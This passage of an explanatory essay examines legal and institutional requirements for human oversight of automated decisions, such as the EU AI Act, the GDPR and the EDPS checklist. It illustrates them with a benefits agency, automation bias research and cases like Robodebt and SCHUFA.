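The Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems. Some are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others are stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, so the agency's system would count. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it and in this case is the agency.

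Article 14 mainly concerns the provider. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
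- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely, for example with a stop button

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. One of them may be the system's operator, according to an explanatory recital of the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the main uses of these systems, are exempt where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate.

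A second person, like a second monitor, helps only if their mistakes differ from the first one's. False matches tend to involve people who look alike, so both checkers may well get the same faces wrong. A second person also adds little after seeing the first one's answer, so "separately" is the most important word in the rule.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer, in this case the agency, must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must monitor the system and tell claimants that it uses one. If it has reason to think the system puts people's health, safety or rights at risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short, because the tax records that reveal misread payslips can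 take longer to arrive.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the EU postponed them in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The regulation also weakened a more general duty on organisations, which previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI and now only have to take measures that support such knowledge.

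### Can anyone enforce awareness of bias?

If a provider tries to satisfy the "remain aware" rule with a paragraph in the manual, there is little reason to expect it to help much. Physicians with 20 hours of training in AI's weaknesses still scored lower when they received flawed advice.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) reject such a narrow reading. They argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a provider must check whether its warnings work. If overseers keep accepting wrong outputs, that could be evidence that the provider has broken the rule, which can lead to a substantial fine.

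This reading gives the rule some force, but it treats bias as a sign of unawareness. An officer can know about automation bias and still miss an error because the payslip is hard to read or 40 more claims are waiting. Courts would find it easier to enforce a duty to reduce the bias than a duty to make people aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves point out that the Act's focus on awareness leaves out measures, such as a lighter workload, that reduce bias without making anyone more aware of it.

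The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the agency decides how many claims an officer reviews and what happens to officers who overrule the system. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer's duty to provide training and support should include measures against the bias. This reading is plausible, but Article 26 does not state it.

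Proving that bias occurred is harder still. One wrong signature could be an ordinary mistake, so a court would need many decisions or an expensive experiment that recreated the officer's working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials and the times recorded for each decision. If the logs showed that an officer had approved 40 refusals at six seconds each without opening a payslip, an expert could confidently say that nobody had reviewed them, but could not tell from the logs whether the cause was misplaced trust, boredom or an impossible quota.

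People sometimes cannot agree on which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and colleagues in which a hiring system's provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The system then invites four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is only 75% of the men's, which breaks the provider's standard, but inviting one more woman would have removed the difference. An overseer who accepts the list may be deferring to the machine, or may have sensibly decided that 20 candidates are too few to judge. EU discrimination law sets no fixed percentage that would settle the question.

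Article 14 could also lead to overcorrection, because it mentions the tendency to trust a system too much but not the tendency to trust it too little. A provider might therefore encourage overseers to reject more outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to a loss of human control. At the benefits agency, this preference could increase the total number of errors, since overturning even 2% of the correct decisions would add more errors than the system makes.

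Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. A standard could then require, for example, training in which people see the system fail, and regulators could update the standard as the evidence changed. It would be much easier to check whether a provider had offered such training than to establish what an officer was aware of.

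Another gap in the rules is that providers may decide for themselves that a system on the sensitive list poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. But a system meant only as support can still influence people through automation bias. The exception does not cover systems that profile individuals, so many benefits and credit systems could not qualify.

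### When does a human count as the decision-maker?

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

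At the benefits agency, 9,415 decisions a day take effect without an officer opening the file. These are plainly automated, so the agency needs a law that authorises them. It is less clear whether decisions on the 585 flagged claims are automated, because an officer signs each one.

The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the EU's data-protection authorities, require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should consider all the relevant data. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's regulator, the AEPD, applies the same test and adds that the person's part must be active, not just symbolic. An officer who compares the payslip with the proposed refusal and can change the result would probably pass, but one who reads only the system's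 summary probably would not.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) took a further step in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman known as OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

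The Court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could get no explanation of the score, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the bank did not know how the score worked. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applied, and the Court left the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

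The gap arose because two companies were involved, so it is unclear how far this reasoning extends to an officer and a system in the same agency. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment broadly. In their view, a decision can count as automated even if a person has full power to change it and the organisation has met its oversight duties under the AI Act.

A broad reading of the law requires a way to tell whether a tool strongly influenced a person or the person honestly agreed with it. Police in Spain followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, according to an audit that the EDPS cites. They may have deferred to the tool, or it may usually have been right. A better test is whether the person had other evidence and would have changed the result if that evidence had pointed the other way. The officer with the payslip has such evidence,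 but a bank clerk with only a SCHUFA score has nothing to check it against.

The UK inherited Article 22 but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which includes the idea of meaningful involvement in the text of the law.

| | EU (GDPR, Article 22) | UK (2025 Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement |
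| Test of human involvement | Regulators' guidance: authority, competence and a look at all relevant data | The organisation must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision; ministers can add detail |
| Starting point | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Allowed with safeguards, but with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records |
| Main safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a right to contest the decision | The same, plus information about the decision |

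The EU and UK tests of human involvement are similar, but failing them has different consequences. An EU agency whose officers only rubber-stamp refusals may be breaking the law by making those decisions at all. A UK agency in the same position can often continue if it informs claimants and lets them challenge the result. The UK approach reduces the incentive to involve a person just for show, but it relies more on claimants to complain.

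The EU's rules may change too. In October 2026, member states agreed a negotiating position on simplifying the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

### Information, authority, time and interface

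Laws that call for "effective" or "meaningful" oversight leave organisations to work out what that involves. The EDPS paper of September 2025 describes the conditions for such oversight, and the EDPS's May 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* turns them into items that EU institutions can check off.

| | What the paper recommends | What the checklist adds |
|---|---|---|
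| Information | Reasons for each decision and a confidence score | Plain-language summaries, and a record that traces each decision to its grounds |
| Authority | Freedom to override without fear of the consequences | A written power to override, and a right to halt the whole system without reprisal |
| Time | Enough time for the difficulty of the case | A maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight, and breaks after demanding decisions |
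| Interface | A clear display that encourages critical thinking | Tests with real operators, easy override buttons and measured reaction times |

The EDPS paper describes two cases in which staff had authority over an automated system in name only, and a better interface would have done little to help them. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups for different levels of help. Advisers could overrule it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or even banned overrides. In Australia, staff formally reviewed the debt notices that a system known as Robodebt sent to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Their targets were based on the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

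The checklist addresses these problems more concretely than the AI Act. A workload limit is easy to check, and a ban on other tasks during oversight fits the finding that people monitor automation worst when they have other work to do. For an officer who spends three minutes on each claim, a sensible limit would be around 112 claims a day.

Other items on the checklist need more thought. It suggests counting how often people override the system, but a low count may only mean that the system works well, and a target would tempt officers to reverse correct decisions. It also suggests sampling a share of decision logs, with 10% as an example. At that rate the agency would have to review 1,000 claims a day, which would take 50 hours at three minutes each, while an office that makes 50 decisions a day would review only five. An audit's precision depends mostly on the number of cases reviewed,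 so a fixed percentage makes a large agency review more cases than it needs to and a small office too few.

The EDPS presents the checklist as a self-assessment tool, not a test of legal compliance. Most of its boxes record whether an arrangement exists, so an agency could tick nearly all of them even if its officers missed most errors. A few items address results, including error-detection rates and regular planted anomalies.

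### Oversight as an excuse for a worse system

Ben Green, a researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, doubts that better conditions would be enough. He reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Second, the promise of oversight makes faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable, so agencies and suppliers can adopt them with a false sense of security and avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause.

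Staff at the Allegheny County hotline corrected many scores that were too low, and Swedish radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it, so the first claim would be too strong if it meant that people never help. But Green's argument only requires that people catch fewer errors than the policy assumes. Suppose the agency could replace its system, which makes 100 errors a day, with a cheaper one that makes 300, and the supplier points out that officers will review every decision. If officers caught 90% of the errors, 30 would remain. If they caught 39%, the share of silent defects that programmers fixed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 183 would remain, nearly twice as many as the better system makes without any review.

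The second claim depends on what an agency would do without an oversight rule. If it would reject the cheaper system, the rule makes things worse by giving it a reason to accept that system. If it would buy the system anyway, even weak review prevents some harm. Green's survey of policies cannot show which case is more common. The EDPS checklist guards against the first case by advising institutions not to deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

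An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports Green's doubts about people's ability to correct a biased system. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions. Some worked without AI, while others received recommendations from either a discriminatory system or one designed to be fair. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but the professionals' own biases still affected them.

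In this experiment, a fairer system improved decisions more than human oversight did. This may be partly because a recruiter who considers one application at a time cannot see that a system prefers men overall. An analyst with figures for each group might have done better, but the experiment did not test that.

In interviews after the experiment, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The EDPS takes this as a sign that an organisation's culture can undermine oversight. Training employees to recognise discrimination will not help much if they believe it benefits the company.

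### Who takes the blame

When oversight fails, the overseer is often the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this role a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argues, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even if they had little control over what happened.

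Elish's examples include Three Mile Island, where accounts of the operators' mistakes drew attention away from the design of the control room, and Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked that aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched off. The pilots put the aircraft into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. They made serious errors, but automation had given them little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, which they had to do once the autopilot switched off. This is one of Bainbridge's ironies.

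The Uber crash in Tempe had a similar aftermath. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The operator had been distracted and was not simply a scapegoat, but Uber's own failings also contributed to the crash, and only the operator received a criminal penalty.

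Fines under the AI Act fall on providers and deployers, not on the individual officer. But the Act does not prevent an agency from disciplining an officer who signed a wrongful refusal. The EDPS checklist calls for a root-cause analysis after each failure. The agency's analysis should include how many claims the officer had to review that day and whether the screen showed the original payslip.

### Rules that assume oversight will fail

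Johann Laux's answer to these problems is to design institutions that don't depend on capable and well-meaning overseers. *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) borrows from democratic theory, in which elections, courts and a free press make governments more trustworthy by assuming that officials may fail. The EDPS lists six principles from Laux's proposal, which the benefits agency could apply as follows:

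- *Justification:* it publishes a report on why it needs the system and what it expects from it.
- *Periodic mandates:* overseers and auditors serve for limited terms or rotate.
- *Collective decisions:* more than one person or body takes part in oversight.
- *Limited competence:* each body has a narrow task, so that none controls the whole process.
- *Accountability in court:* claimants can challenge both the decision and the way the agency oversees the system.
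- *Transparency:* the agency discloses how oversight works, whether it relies on AI, and how well it performed in tests.

These principles address overseers' motives better than their ability. Rotation makes overseers less likely to become loyal to a supplier, but it also moves them on just as they learn to recognise errors. Having several overseers can correct one person's bias, though the EDPS notes that it does not guarantee greater competence. If they all work for the same employer, they may also share the loyalty that Gaudeul and colleagues found. The powers of courts and outside auditors therefore matter more than the number of officers who sign off.

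Green also favours institutional oversight, but would start it earlier, before an agency uses an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to demanding experiments. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but only an experiment, perhaps with planted errors, can show whether people press it when they should. Laux and Ruschemeier consider such an experiment a potential gold standard but doubt that lawmakers will want to require it for every high-risk system.

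A convincing test before launch would take officers hundreds of hours. Suppose the agency wanted to see how officers handled 200 planted errors. If it put them in half of the claims, officers would have to read only 400 claims, which takes 20 hours at three minutes each. But people miss more errors when errors are rare, so this test would probably overstate how well officers catch them. With one error in every 50 claims, officers would have to read 10,000 claims, which takes 500 hours. It would take less extra time to launch in a single district, where officers would be reading real claims anyway, and to expand only if they caught enough errors.

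The agency would still have to decide what "enough" means. A legal minimum of 70%, say, would be simple to enforce but hard to justify for every kind of system. It would also give agencies a reason to plant easy errors. The required rate could instead depend on how the agency justifies using the system. If the agency promises fewer than 50 wrong decisions a day and its system makes 100, officers have to catch more than half of them. If they can't, the agency needs a better system or a weaker promise.

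### The value of someone who can answer

People may also want a human in charge for reasons largely unrelated to catching errors. A claimant can explain to an officer why last month's payslip was unusual, ask for reasons and demand a correction. Article 22 directly protects some of this by giving people the right to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. A conversation can also uncover errors that a routine check would miss, because the claimant brings evidence that the system never had.

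An officer who catches few individual errors can still be useful if they can stop the system. If two phone calls lead the officer to suspect that the system misreads the new payslip, halting the claims that include it could prevent 50 wrong decisions a day. A catch rate based on single files would leave out 48 of these.

Elish's argument limits this defence. Holding someone responsible for a result they could not have changed is unfair, and it gives those who could have changed it less reason to act. It is fair to hold an officer with three minutes per claim responsible for ignoring a payslip that was open on the screen. The manager who set that limit, and whoever approved the system, should answer for the errors that nobody could have found in three minutes.
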